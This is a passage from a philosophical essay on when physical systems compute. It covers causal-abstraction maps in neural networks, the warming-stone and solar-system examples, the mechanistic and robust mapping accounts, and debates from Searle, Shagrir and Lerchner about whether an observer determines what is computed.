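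Geiger and colleagues grant that many people will deny that the second circuit really uses this algorithm. They reply that we use causal explanations to work out what would happen if we changed something and how to control it. Even a very strange translation lets us control the system completely and change one variable without disturbing the others. They think instead that such translations are poor explanations because they don't help us predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by the ordinary algorithm should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down.

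One of the Pythia experiments supports them. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. The map for the untrained model failed. With the fully trained model, a non-linear map still matched perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. We would expect this difference if training had given the model a general way of finding the right name, while the untrained model's map had memorized particular names.

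Geiger and colleagues add that even many-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the mappings whose existence the theorem guarantees. That is true for the copying algorithm, but such networks learned mappings for several other algorithms almost perfectly. The mappings that hid the difference between the two logical formulas also worked on interventions outside their training data. Predicting new examples of the same kind therefore isn't a strict enough test, and someone has to decide which unfamiliar cases the explanation should cover. Geiger and colleagues accept this, since they think good explanations depend on what people want to know.

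That is a reasonable position on computational explanation, but it doesn't support computational sufficiency, which they don't set out to defend. If any translation is allowed, two networks that meet the theorem's assumptions and behave identically implement all the same algorithms for their task, however differently they work inside. If algorithms alone determined minds, these networks would be mentally alike, which is the behaviourism that Putnam predicted. A defender of sufficiency therefore has to limit which translations count, and the limit can't depend on anyone's interests.

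### How complicated may the map be?

Researchers often allow only linear maps, such as rotations. They have a good reason, based on how the network works rather than on their own preferences. A later layer starts by adding up weighted activations, so it can easily use information that such a sum can extract. But the restriction is too strict as a general rule. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a pattern of activations encodes a symbol, and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear map would miss this encoding, even though the network uses it.

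In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes ranking interpretations instead of setting a limit. An interpretation consists of two functions, one from physical states to the states of an abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. Every true statement about what the machine would do in other circumstances must correspond to a true statement about what the physical system would do. Among interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers simpler ones.

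One objection is that simplicity depends on the language we use. In a language with a single word for "in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute", Putnam's grouping is easy to describe. This matters little when one map is much simpler than the other. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description, switching between general programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount. A rotation of sixteen neurons never needs more than 256 numbers, whereas a table listing the result of every swap grows with the number of inputs, so with enough inputs the rotation has the shorter description in any such language. But the non-linear maps in the experiments also have a fixed size, so the choice of language could matter when comparing them with a rotation.

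We can avoid choosing a cut-off by measuring how complicated a map has to be before it fits. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The required complexity fell as the model learned the task, which is evidence that something inside it had changed. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the trained model stores the information linearly, but admit that they can't justify the inference formally. Curtis-Trudel lets context settle the labels and argues that the choice of labels need not be arbitrary. That is plausible for a laptop, whose designers decided which voltages stand for 1, but in a trained network the labels are what researchers are trying to discover.

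Even the simplest maps can mislead us about what a network computes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose we choose a coordinate halfway between the neuron and that direction, then swap its value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman. Half the difference in the neuron's activation is then added along the direction that controls the verb. If the difference is large enough, the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper also reports real cases in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using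 linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

So simplicity is good evidence about what a network computes, but a poor candidate for what makes a computation real. The gender map is very simple but still wrong, because it joins a record of the input to a means of changing the output, and the model never connects the two. It is also hard to see why a creature's pain should depend on how briefly someone could describe its brain. A defender of sufficiency would do better to require that the system's own causal pathways make the connection. Nobody has yet stated that requirement precisely, and *Parasite Features* uses an informal notion of when two directions in a network operate independently.

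## A stone warming in the sun: which things compute?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a stone and a NOT gate to compare theories of implementation. The stone warms in the morning sun one degree at a time, from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The NOT gate is a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if we feed its output back into its input and start it at 0, it goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the stone's temperatures match the gate's states in the right order. On the simple mapping account, this match is enough for the stone to have run the gate's computation.

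Stricter accounts rule out this mapping. The counterfactual account requires that the stone would also go from T to T+1 in circumstances that didn't arise, but a stone at T in the evening may cool down instead. The causal account requires that being at T causes the stone to reach T+1, but the sun causes the warming. The dispositional account requires a tendency to move from each state to the next, as salt tends to dissolve in water, but a stone at T has no tendency of its own to get warmer.

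All three verdicts depend on what we treat as normal surroundings. A NOT gate does nothing without electricity, but nobody concludes that it doesn't compute. Suppose we put the stone under a heat lamp and treat the lamp as its power supply. A stone at T will now always go to T+1, and a stone at T+2 to T+3, until it is as hot as the lamp can make it. The lamp supplies energy to the stone as a battery does to the gate, and with that energy, being at T makes the stone go to T+1 just as being at 0 makes the gate go to 1. So these accounts exclude the stone in the sun mainly because sunshine is unreliable, which hardly seems to be the reason a stone isn't a computer.

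They also exclude only one mapping. A NOT gate with feedback cycles between two states, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems implement that cycle. A stone containing a reliable clock can go through 0, 1, 0, 1 regardless of its temperature, and even a stone without a clock implements a single-state automaton. On all three accounts, everything computes something, a view called limited pancomputationalism.

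### Does the solar system compute?

Chalmers accepts that every system implements some computation, since every system has some causal organization. He thinks his theory would be empty only if every system implemented every computation. Scheutz, who also defends a causal account, accepts limited pancomputationalism too. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia associates with him, everything performs a few computations, some of which encode the others, much as a count of seconds contains a count of minutes.

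Campbell and Yang (2021), in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, reach the same view from the counterfactual account. They say that a system computes a function if, under some mapping, putting it in any input state would reliably lead to the state that represents the right output. Let the input be the positions, velocities and masses of the sun, planets and smaller bodies at one time, and the output their state at a later time. If we could rearrange the planets, they would still follow the laws of motion from their new positions. So the solar system computes those laws, and any other deterministic system computes whatever function its own laws describe.

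Copeland had tried to avoid this conclusion. Besides an honest labelling, he required a computing system to have an architecture (a set of parts with basic operations) and an algorithm that uses those operations. One algorithm for calculating orbits, for example, shifts the binary digits in a register one place to the right. The solar system has no registers, and Copeland thought it ludicrous to suppose otherwise. He challenged anyone who believed that the solar system computes to describe its architecture and algorithm.

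Campbell and Yang answer with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together by fixed rules. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight rules are enough. They instead let each cell's next value depend on the whole row. They then describe the Earth's position in binary digits. The first digit marks which half of an axis the Earth is in, the second which half of that half, and so on. With three digits for each of two axes, the Earth might be at 110 and 000, and next at 011 and 000. Six rules, one for each cell, take the row from 110000 to 011000. We can add more digits for precision, and more cells for the other planets and for velocities and masses.

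We need 384 rules to cover all 64 patterns of six cells. We can write the rules in advance because astronomers can predict where the planets will go, and the rules hold wherever the planets start. By Copeland's own standards, this is an honest labelling of a machine with an architecture and an algorithm, so Campbell and Yang conclude that his account also leads to limited pancomputationalism.

Copeland could reply that someone might reprogram such an automaton to play chess, which nobody could do with the solar system. Campbell and Yang answer that the boundary between a machine's architecture and its program is conventional. If a switch must always stay off, the machine computes the same thing whether we weld the switch, padlock it or hang a "do not touch" notice on it. We can likewise treat the 384 rules as part of a fixed machine that only simulates planets.

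This is a good reply, but the automaton is open to two objections. First, its algorithm is just a list of what happens next. With 100 cells it would need about 1.27 × 10³² rules, and Copeland could reasonably require an algorithm to build its results from a small stock of simple operations. The second objection, which is more serious, is that the automaton rounds. Two positions of the Earth can share all their recorded digits and still lead to different digits at the next step, if one is closer to the edge of its region. However many digits we keep, the automaton will sometimes get the last one wrong.

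Engineers design digital circuits to prevent such errors. Slightly different low voltages all count as 0, and each stage of the circuit pushes its output back towards a standard value, so small differences don't build up. The solar system differs physically from a laptop in having no such correction. This difference doesn't refute limited pancomputationalism, because an automaton with only one state needs no correction. To exclude that case, Copeland would have to deny that "stay as you are" is an algorithm. That seems fair, but his account would then need a minimum standard for algorithms, which he didn't give.

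### Too many computations at once

Piccinini's main objection to limited pancomputationalism is that it still attributes too many computations to each system. Astronomers can model a galaxy as a cellular automaton with different cell sizes, time steps and rules, or they can use a Turing machine that computes the same function. If an accurate computational description is enough for a system to compute, the galaxy performs an unlimited number of computations at once, one for each such description. Piccinini thinks computers and brains compute in a different sense.

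Only part of this objection works against Chalmers. A Turing machine that predicts a galaxy has a head that moves along a tape. No part of the galaxy corresponds to that head, so the galaxy doesn't implement the machine if each part of the machine must map to a separate part of the galaxy. The descriptions with different cell sizes and time steps are harder to exclude. But Chalmers accepts that a system implements many computations, which is compatible with both of the computationalist's theses, and he denies that any one mapping gives "the" computation of a physical object. Someone who wants a single computation could look for it at the most fundamental level of physics, but would then have to hold that the physical world is fundamentally computational.

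In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini raise a different objection to the step from "everything has a causal structure" to "everything computes". Even in a computer chip, most of what the electrons do has no counterpart in the program. A computation therefore doesn't mirror the chip's causal structure, and is even less likely to mirror a stone's. This counts against identifying computation with a thing's whole causal structure. Chalmers requires only that some grouping of the thing's states have the right causal relations, so he can agree that the program leaves out most of the physics.

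### Machines whose job is to compute

Those who want to exclude stones and galaxies altogether have to add something that isn't just a tighter mapping. For semantic accounts, such as Shagrir's, the addition is representation, and a stone represents nothing. Piccinini's mechanistic account uses function instead. A functional mechanism is a system of organized parts, each of which has a job to do. The heart is one, because its chambers and valves work together to pump blood. On the mechanistic account a physical system computes if it meets three conditions:

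1. It is a functional mechanism.
2. It has the function of processing medium-independent vehicles. A vehicle is whatever the mechanism processes, such as a string of high and low voltages. It is medium-independent if the processing depends only on differences between its parts, such as which are high and which are low, and not on what it is made of.
3. It processes them according to a rule, which specifies an output for each input and, where they matter, for each internal state.

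The rule doesn't specify a material, so gears, magnets or valves could implement it too if they had enough distinct states and affected one another in the right way. Different kinds of vehicle give different kinds of computation. Digital computers process strings of discrete states, whose order matters. Analog computers process continuously varying quantities, and quantum computers process qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1.

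The stone in the sun fails the first condition because warming up isn't its function and its parts have no functions. Giving the stone a use doesn't make it compute. A stone in a sauna has the function of storing and releasing heat, but that function requires heat specifically, so its vehicle isn't medium-independent. A device that replaced each digit it received with a random one would have a medium-independent vehicle but no rule relating inputs to outputs.

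Functions also make mistakes possible. Suppose a damaged calculator adds 17 and 25 and displays 43. On the causal account, it has correctly computed some other function, because it went through a causal process that fits that function. On the mechanistic account, it has miscomputed, because its job was to add. A defender of the causal account can say that the calculator failed to do what its designers intended, but nobody designed the brain, and neurologists still want to say that an injured visual system works badly. The stone can't miscompute, since nothing has gone wrong if a cloud passes and it cools from T+1 back to T.

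### One bit too many

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account, which excluded Putnam's rock, also excludes the stone without appealing to functions. In full, it holds that a physical system implements a computation if:

1. Each value of each variable in the computation corresponds to physical states of some part of the system.
2. Whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the corresponding physical states follow one another in the same way.
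3. Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

The stone fails the third condition by 1 bit. Suppose we look at the stone at one of its four steps, each equally likely, without knowing which. Identifying the step takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A temperature of T+2 occurs only at the third step, so it gives us both bits. The label 0 occurs at the first and third steps, so it leaves two candidates and gives us only 1 bit. The stone's temperature contains a bit that the computational state lacks, so the mapping isn't robust.

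A heat lamp doesn't help the stone meet this condition, because the temperature still identifies the step however reliably it rises. The condition also excludes Chalmers's clock and dial, which satisfied the counterfactual condition. When clock readings are mapped to the states of a traffic light over seven steps, each reading identifies the step and so gives about 2.8 bits, while "amber", which occurs at two of the seven steps, gives only 1.8. Kersten (2026), in a review of *The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction like Chalmers's because it violates the third condition.

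In a working NOT gate, a low voltage at the first step is just like a low voltage at the third, so the voltage and the label both give 1 bit. But the gate's battery is slightly flatter at the third step, so a complete physical description would also reveal the step. *The Robust Mapping Account of Implementation* (2022) deals with this by allowing only physical states that are relevant to the computation. An opponent might make the same move for the stone by saying that only whether its temperature is an odd or even number of degrees above T is relevant. But the battery's charge and the gate's output belong to different parts of the device, and we could replace the battery without changing the output. The stone has only one temperature, and nothing in the stone responds to whether it is odd or even. A little vagueness remains, because someone has to decide how small a difference in voltage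 counts as a different physical state.

Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out both unlimited and limited pancomputationalism, but it probably still counts some natural objects as computing. A pendulum that keeps swinging to the same height seems to implement the two-state cycle robustly, because we can't tell how many swings it has made from finding it on the left. They could accept this without much loss to their account. In an earlier paper, *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems* (2017), they argued that modest pancomputationalist claims amount to little more than noticing causal similarities between physical processes and the most primitive computing processes.

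The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Does the warming stone run 0101? | Reason | Does everything compute something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Its temperatures match the run in order | Yes |
| Counterfactual | No | In the evening, T might not lead to T+1 | Yes |
| Causal | No | The sun causes the change, not the stone's being at T | Yes |
| Dispositional | No | A stone at T has no tendency to warm up | Yes |
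| Mechanistic | No | Neither the stone nor its parts have the job of computing | No |
| Robust mapping | No | The temperature gives 2 bits and the label 1 | No |

A robust mapping can exist even if nobody could use the system as a computer, so a mechanism too large for anyone to operate could still implement a computation. Anderson and Piccinini reserve the term "strong" for descriptions of systems that an agent could use to compute with inputs the agent chooses. In *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, their reply to Miłkowski (2024), they explain that such a system must do all the computing itself, with none done by the equipment that encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. That requirement would exclude the untrained Pythia models, where the fitted map seemed to do much of the computing.

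### Is a line between computers and stones worth having?

Campbell and Yang think that limited pancomputationalism is no problem for computationalism. They distinguish the everyday sense of "compute", which doesn't apply to puddles or planets, from the technical sense that a theory of the mind needs. In the technical sense, the brain and the solar system both compute, but they perform very different computations, and only the brain's support a mind. This seems right for computational sufficiency. The thesis is about particular computations, so it is threatened only if stones perform those computations, and a counterfactual or causal account rules this out if it requires enough internal structure.

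Piccinini objects that on the counterfactual account, nothing distinguishes a computational explanation from an ordinary causal one. Campbell and Yang reply, "So what?", since they are happy for mental states to have causal explanations. But then "computation explains cognition" means little more than that cognition has causes we can describe abstractly, which many critics of computationalism would accept. On Piccinini's accounts, it is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. The counterfactual account weakens this general claim more than it weakens the science, because a claim that the visual system performs a particular calculation can be false on any of the stricter accounts.

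In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) doubts that anyone needs a general line between things that compute and things that don't. He again compares this to counting, where we choose to count cards or packs depending on our question. Anderson and Piccinini answer that a count depends on how we divide things up, which a concept alone doesn't settle. If someone arranges a thousand cat statues in the shape of a cat, there are a thousand small cat statues and one large one. But once we choose a division, the number is an objective fact. They say the groupings that make a stone run any program we like capture nothing about how the stone is built or how it changes. That is a good reason to reject those groupings, but it doesn't show that science needs a single line for every purpose. Curtis-Trudel allows that the robust condition may be the best choice for some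 purposes.

The robust account may also be harder to apply to brains than to electronics. Williams (2024) points out in *It takes two to make a view go right* that the book uses mappings to explain computation in artifacts but returns to mechanisms for the brain. Anderson and Piccinini say that the two accounts are compatible and that researchers must look for the brain's robust mappings by experiment. The third condition could make those mappings hard to establish. A neuron that has been firing for a while is in a different physical state from a rested one, so its exact state may reveal more about what came before than the label "firing" does. Researchers would have to show either that fatigue is irrelevant, like the battery's charge, or that it is part of the computation.

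Miłkowski questions medium independence, a requirement that Anderson and Piccinini still apply to the brain. They define it in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a system can vary. He replies that we can explain even an explosion of hydrogen and oxygen in those terms. Two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule have 18 degrees of freedom, as do the two water molecules they form, and the explosion comes from the way energy spreads among those degrees of freedom. If explosions qualify, the requirement excludes very little. The example isn't decisive, because the energy released depends on the particular bonds between hydrogen and oxygen, and something else with 18 degrees of freedom needn't explode. But it does show that how the parts are organized is harder to separate from what they are made of than the definition suggests.

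The mechanistic account's reliance on function is the part that is hardest to defend. Coelho Mollo notes in *Against computational perspectivalism* that natural purposes play a crucial role in Piccinini's version. In a comment under his post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini explains that a system's functions are contributions to the goals of organisms. Campbell and Yang call it "heroic" to assume that anyone can give an adequate theory of objective functions, since philosophers have tried for decades without agreeing on one. The lack of an agreed theory does limited damage to computational explanation, because biologists already explain the heart by what it is for without one.

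Computational sufficiency is harder to defend if computing requires a function. Suppose a brain formed by chance in a tank of chemicals, and its neurons affected one another exactly as yours do. If it contributed to no organism's goals, it would have no function on Piccinini's theory, so it wouldn't compute, and nobody could argue that it had a mind because of what it computed. Similarly, a computer simulating a brain would compute only because its makers or users had a purpose for it, even though their purposes don't affect what happens inside it. Chalmers, who thinks mental properties depend on causal organization, can't accept this. Anderson and Piccinini can, because they think consciousness most likely requires physical qualities in addition to computation.

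## One logic gate, two functions: does an observer decide what is computed?

The accounts on which a warming stone is not a computer all assume that facts about an object settle what it computes. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, denied that the physical facts could ever settle this. His best-known claim there is that a wall runs WordStar, but his argument relied more on a claim about symbols.

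### Searle's wall

Turing defined his machine by what it does with the symbols 0 and 1, such as rewriting a 0 as a 1. A home computer contains no such symbols, only voltages that we can treat as 0s and 1s. A computer could also be made of cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons. Searle thinks computers differ in this respect from carburettors, which we define by their physical effects and so can't make out of pigeons. In his view, we define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, and its physics matters only because it has to allow that assignment.

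Searle concludes, first, that everything computes. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall runs any program a brain runs. His second conclusion, which he considers worse, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", where syntax is whatever makes something a symbol of a certain type, such as a 1. On his view, a voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as one.

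Searle didn't construct a mapping for his wall, as Putnam did for the rock. He even thought a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. The replies to Putnam therefore don't refute Searle's second claim. Searle also accepted that scientists might discover events in his brain with the same pattern as a running copy of vi, a text editor. But he held that the brain would not be *functioning* as a computer unless someone interpreted it as one. Similarly, a natural object shaped like a chair wouldn't function as a chair until somebody used it or regarded it as one.

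A computer from a shop has a user, but a brain has none unless we imagine a little person inside it who reads the results. Searle concludes that a visual system doesn't really compute an object's shape from its shading, just as a nail doesn't use the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to move.

The comparison with chairs concedes a good deal, because an object has the shape of a chair whether or not anyone sits on it, and a brain could have the pattern of vi whether or not anyone used it. Both of the computationalist's theses can be about the pattern, provided that it includes what the brain would do with other inputs. Searle objects that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material, so it can't explain anything. He admits that this is puzzling, since we do explain a key's effect by saying that the machine was running vi and not emacs, another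 editor. He answers that such explanations refer to the programmer's intentions. But someone who found the machine and knew nothing about programmers could work out which of the two programs it was running and predict the effects of keys that nobody had yet pressed, so the explanation doesn't seem to depend on those intentions.

It does need the physical pattern to belong to one program and not another, and even very small circuits make that hard to guarantee.

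### One table of voltages, two readings

Bishop and Nasuto describe a logic gate with two inputs and one output, and credit the example to a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. The gate's output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false: false | true, true: true |
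| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true: true | false, false: false |

If 5 volts means true, the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means true, it computes OR, because one true input is enough to make the output true. Searle's wall example relied on some pattern that nobody had specified, but both readings of the gate are easy to state, and the gate matches every line of the table whenever we test it.

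Larger circuits can also be read in two ways. For example, an adder for eight-digit binary numbers turns 17 and 25 into 42. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same voltages stand for inputs of 238 and 230 and an output of 213. The circuit now computes a different function, which adds the two numbers and 1, then subtracts 256 if the total is too large for eight digits. Bishop and Nasuto say that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, but that what a system computes is always relative to an observer's choice of mapping.

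Swapping the labels does not change the gate's structure. Three of the four input combinations give one output and the fourth gives the other, even if we choose the labels separately for each of the three wires. So no choice of labels makes the gate compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true and therefore gives each output twice. If we connect a lamp to the gate, we can say that it lights when both inputs are at 5 volts or that it stays dark when either is at 0. Both describe the same behaviour, just as "AND" and "OR" name the same structure. A computationalist can accept both names, since neither sufficiency nor explanation depends on which one we use.

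### A gate with three ranges of voltage

Shagrir describes a gate that is harder to deal with. It responds to three ranges of voltage: high (H, 7 to 10 volts), medium (M, 4 to 6) and low (L, 0 to 3). Its output is H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise:

| | Input 2 is H | Input 2 is M | Input 2 is L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 is H | H | M | M |
| Input 1 is M | M | M | M |
| Input 1 is L | M | M | L |

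If H counts as 1 and both M and L count as 0, the gate computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If instead M and H both count as 1 and only L counts as 0, the gate computes OR, because it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. The two readings group the voltages differently, but they don't swap the labels, since higher voltages stand for 1 in both.

Grouping voltages differently can change which function a gate computes in ways that relabeling them can't. Shagrir's second gate gives H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. It computes XOR if only H counts as 1, and OR if M does too. If we feed the same two inputs to both gates, we get a device that Block used to illustrate addition. With H on both inputs, the first gate gives H and the second gives M. When only H counts as 1, we read this as 10, the binary numeral for 2, so the device has added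 1 and 1. When M also counts as 1, the device is a pair of OR gates, and we read the same voltages as 11.

Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation. He claims much less than Putnam did, because he doesn't say that every object implements several complex automata, or that any object implements them all. But his result avoids the usual objections to Putnam's rock, because each group consists of neighbouring voltages and the gates would also respond correctly to inputs they never receive. The result also extends to large machines. Shagrir says that for any combinatorial-state automaton, we could construct a system that implements both it and another automaton with the same number of gates. The two might be logically equivalent, but he reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the chance of this is close to zero with five or more such gates.

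### Content, use or neither

Shagrir uses the gate to argue for a semantic account of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify the system by what it computes, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts.
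4. The system's internal physical properties can't determine it, since the same properties implement all of the automata. The contents of its states, meaning what they represent, can.
5. So what a system computes depends partly on the contents of its states.

Suppose the first gate is part of a sensor in which L and M both stand for apples and H stands for oranges. L and M then have the same content, so the gate computes AND. If we move the sensor to surroundings where M stands for oranges, the gate computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change the function, because it depends only on which of L, M and H have the same content.

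This doesn't mean that an observer decides everything. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, agreed with Searle that we decide to describe the brain as a computer and don't discover that it is one, but he thought there was still something to discover. The states of a chess program represent positions on a board because people interpret them that way, whereas a brain state may represent something regardless of how anyone interprets it. He added that a stomach may also carry information about recent meals without anyone's help, so having content isn't enough to set brains apart.

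Piccinini objects that the semantic account makes some theories of the mind circular. Many philosophers hope to explain how brain states represent anything by appealing to what the brain computes, which won't work if computing already requires representation. Shagrir replies that such a theory can succeed if it also explains the relevant representations without mentioning minds or meanings. That is a fair answer, but it relies heavily on a theory of representation that we don't yet have. Shagrir acknowledges that defenders of computational sufficiency have an easier reply, which is that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, whether or not we call the implementation a computation.

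The rest of the machine might also determine what the gate computes. Suppose we connect the gate's output to a relay, a switch that closes when the voltage passes a threshold. If the threshold is 6.5 volts, L and M both leave the relay open, so it closes only when both inputs are H. If the threshold is 3.5 volts, M and H both close the relay, so it stays open only when both inputs are L. An engineer could find out which relay the machine contains without knowing what any voltage stands for. This answer suits the mechanistic account because it relies on how a mechanism's parts work together.

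Shagrir prefers content, but use seems a better guide when we want to explain what a machine does. If L stood for apples and M for pears, and no other part responded to the difference, the difference in content would not affect the machine's behaviour. A machine that contained both relays would use the gate for AND and for OR, and we would have no reason to choose between them. Use cannot settle which function the gate computes when the output goes only to a voltmeter. In that case the person who reads the meter decides, as Searle says.

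Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo think the gate's computation is the structure that both readings share. Coelho Mollo describes this structure as three classes of voltage and the table that connects them. On their view, whether the gate is an AND gate or an OR gate is a separate question, which we don't have to settle to say what the gate computes.

Shagrir objects that a sensor with two ranges and a sensor with three could then never perform the same computation, even if both did their job by computing AND. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because the sensor with three ranges can do more. But if the gate turned out to respond differently to 1 volt and 2 volts, its computation would no longer be the one we thought it was, and perhaps no two physical devices would compute the same thing. Dewhurst admits that this is a serious issue and suggests that experts can pick out the properties relevant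 to whatever they are explaining. Shagrir points out that this helps only if computing AND is one of the properties they may pick, which was already Shagrir's view.

The proposal would also weaken the case for computational sufficiency. Suppose surgeons replace a neuron with a chip that does the same job but has one extra voltage range that never affects the rest of the brain. If only the complete structure counts, the brain now performs a different computation, so we could no longer argue that the mind stays the same because the computation does.

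### Two minds in one machine

In 2012 Shagrir used simultaneous implementation to argue against the sufficiency thesis. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, and one system can implement two complex automata at once, then one system might have two minds. Both would depend on the same parts at the same time, and they would differ only in how we group the voltages. We then couldn't conclude from the physical facts about a brain that it supports only one mind.

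For this to happen, the second automaton must also be of a kind that suffices for a mind. Gates with three ranges make that difficult. Suppose a gate computes NOT when only H counts as 1. L and M then both count as 0, so the gate must turn both into H. If we now count M as 1 as well, L and M stand for 0 and 1, but both still lead to H, which stands for 1. Under this second reading, the gate therefore outputs 1 whatever its input. A gate that computes XOR when only H counts as 1 can compute only OR or a constant 1 under the second reading. An automaton whose gates compute only these functions is unlikely to suffice for a mind.

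Four ranges would remove the restriction, because each wire could then carry two independent digits, with the lowest range standing for 00, the next for 01, the next for 10 and the highest for 11. A machine built this way could run two unrelated programs with the same wiring. But we could also change one program's digits without changing the other's, so the machine would be much like two computers that share their wires. Shagrir's inference shows that sufficiency has a strange consequence, but it doesn't refute someone who, like Chalmers, is prepared to accept two minds in one machine.

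### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a stronger conclusion than Searle or Shagrir. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* he argues that computation presupposes conscious experience and so can't produce it. The argument has six steps:

1. To describe a physical process as a computation, we need a map from physical states to abstract ones.
2. Physics can provide stable states, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts. It doesn't provide an alphabet, which is a finite set of symbols with a rule for which physical states count as which symbol.
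3. The same states fit many alphabets. One series of voltages could be a melody, the same melody played backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise.
4. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these, so someone has to choose. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.
5. A mapmaker needs concepts, such as the concept of red, and forms them by finding what many experiences have in common.
6. So there must be experience before there can be computation, and no computation, however complex, can give rise to experience.

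Lerchner thinks adding a body doesn't help. A robot's sensor turns heat into a voltage and then into a number, but the number means something only because a mapmaker calibrated the converter. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

Step 3 combines two kinds of freedom. The melody and the share prices differ in what the voltages stand for. A circuit that sorts numbers does the same thing whether they stand for pitches or prices, so this need not be a difference in computation. Whether we can also read the melody backward depends on the voltages. If a device goes through 2, 2, 2 and 5 volts, we can read this as the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which is G, G, G, E flat. We can't read it as E flat, G, G, G, because 2 volts would have to stand for both notes, unless we use tiny differences between the three 2-volt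 states, much as Putnam separated one minute of the rock from another.

Lerchner's example has the same weakness as Putnam's rock, because a series of voltages is also only a trace. Shagrir's gate would have been a stronger example, since it responds correctly to every input.

Step 6 doesn't follow even if we grant the others. Everest was higher than its neighbours before anyone had the concepts and unit of length needed to state its height. Similarly, describing a process as a computation may require a conscious person, but the structure they describe exists without one. Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. He would answer that in a brain the physical process itself constitutes the experience. A functionalist can say the same about a suitable chip,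 so his answer assumes the point in dispute.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply to Lerchner in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree that consciousness can't depend on symbols that somebody assigns from outside. But they say that Lerchner treats three kinds of choice as if they were one:

- Choosing labels means deciding, for example, whether to call a voltage 1 or 0, or whether to read a series as Beethoven or share prices.
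- Choosing a partition means deciding where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider.
- Choosing a grain means deciding how finely to distinguish the system's states.

Only the choice of labels is arbitrary, because changing a label changes no prediction about the system. Experiments can refute a partition. For example, someone who groups M with L predicts that replacing one with the other will never move the relay, which is false if the relay closes at 3.5 volts. Ma and Kanai think that once we have a well-tested partition, the system's own dynamics determine the grain. One way to find this grain is to pick the one with the most effective information, which measures how much intervening on a system's present state tells us about its next state.

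They propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for what makes a system conscious. First, the property must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that leaves its dynamics unchanged, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the names of the axes. Second, the property must depend on variables that constrain one another in a way we can detect by intervening on them.

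A bimetallic strip, which bends when it gets warmer, meets the first criterion but not the second, because it has only one relevant variable. A lookup table that reproduces another system's answers also fails the second, because changing its internal states doesn't have the effects it would have in the original. A small network of units meets both if it settles into stored patterns and returns to them after a slight disturbance. Nobody, including Ma and Kanai, thinks such a network is conscious. They offer necessary conditions and leave the rest to theories of consciousness.

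The distinction between labels and partitions is a good answer to Lerchner, whose melody example depends mostly on labels. But Ma and Kanai don't claim that a system selects its own partition, so the grain is independent of observers only after researchers have settled the partition on other grounds. They also concede that researchers must choose between effective information and rival measures, and that this choice depends partly on the researchers' theory of consciousness.

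### Does a mechanism still need an observer?

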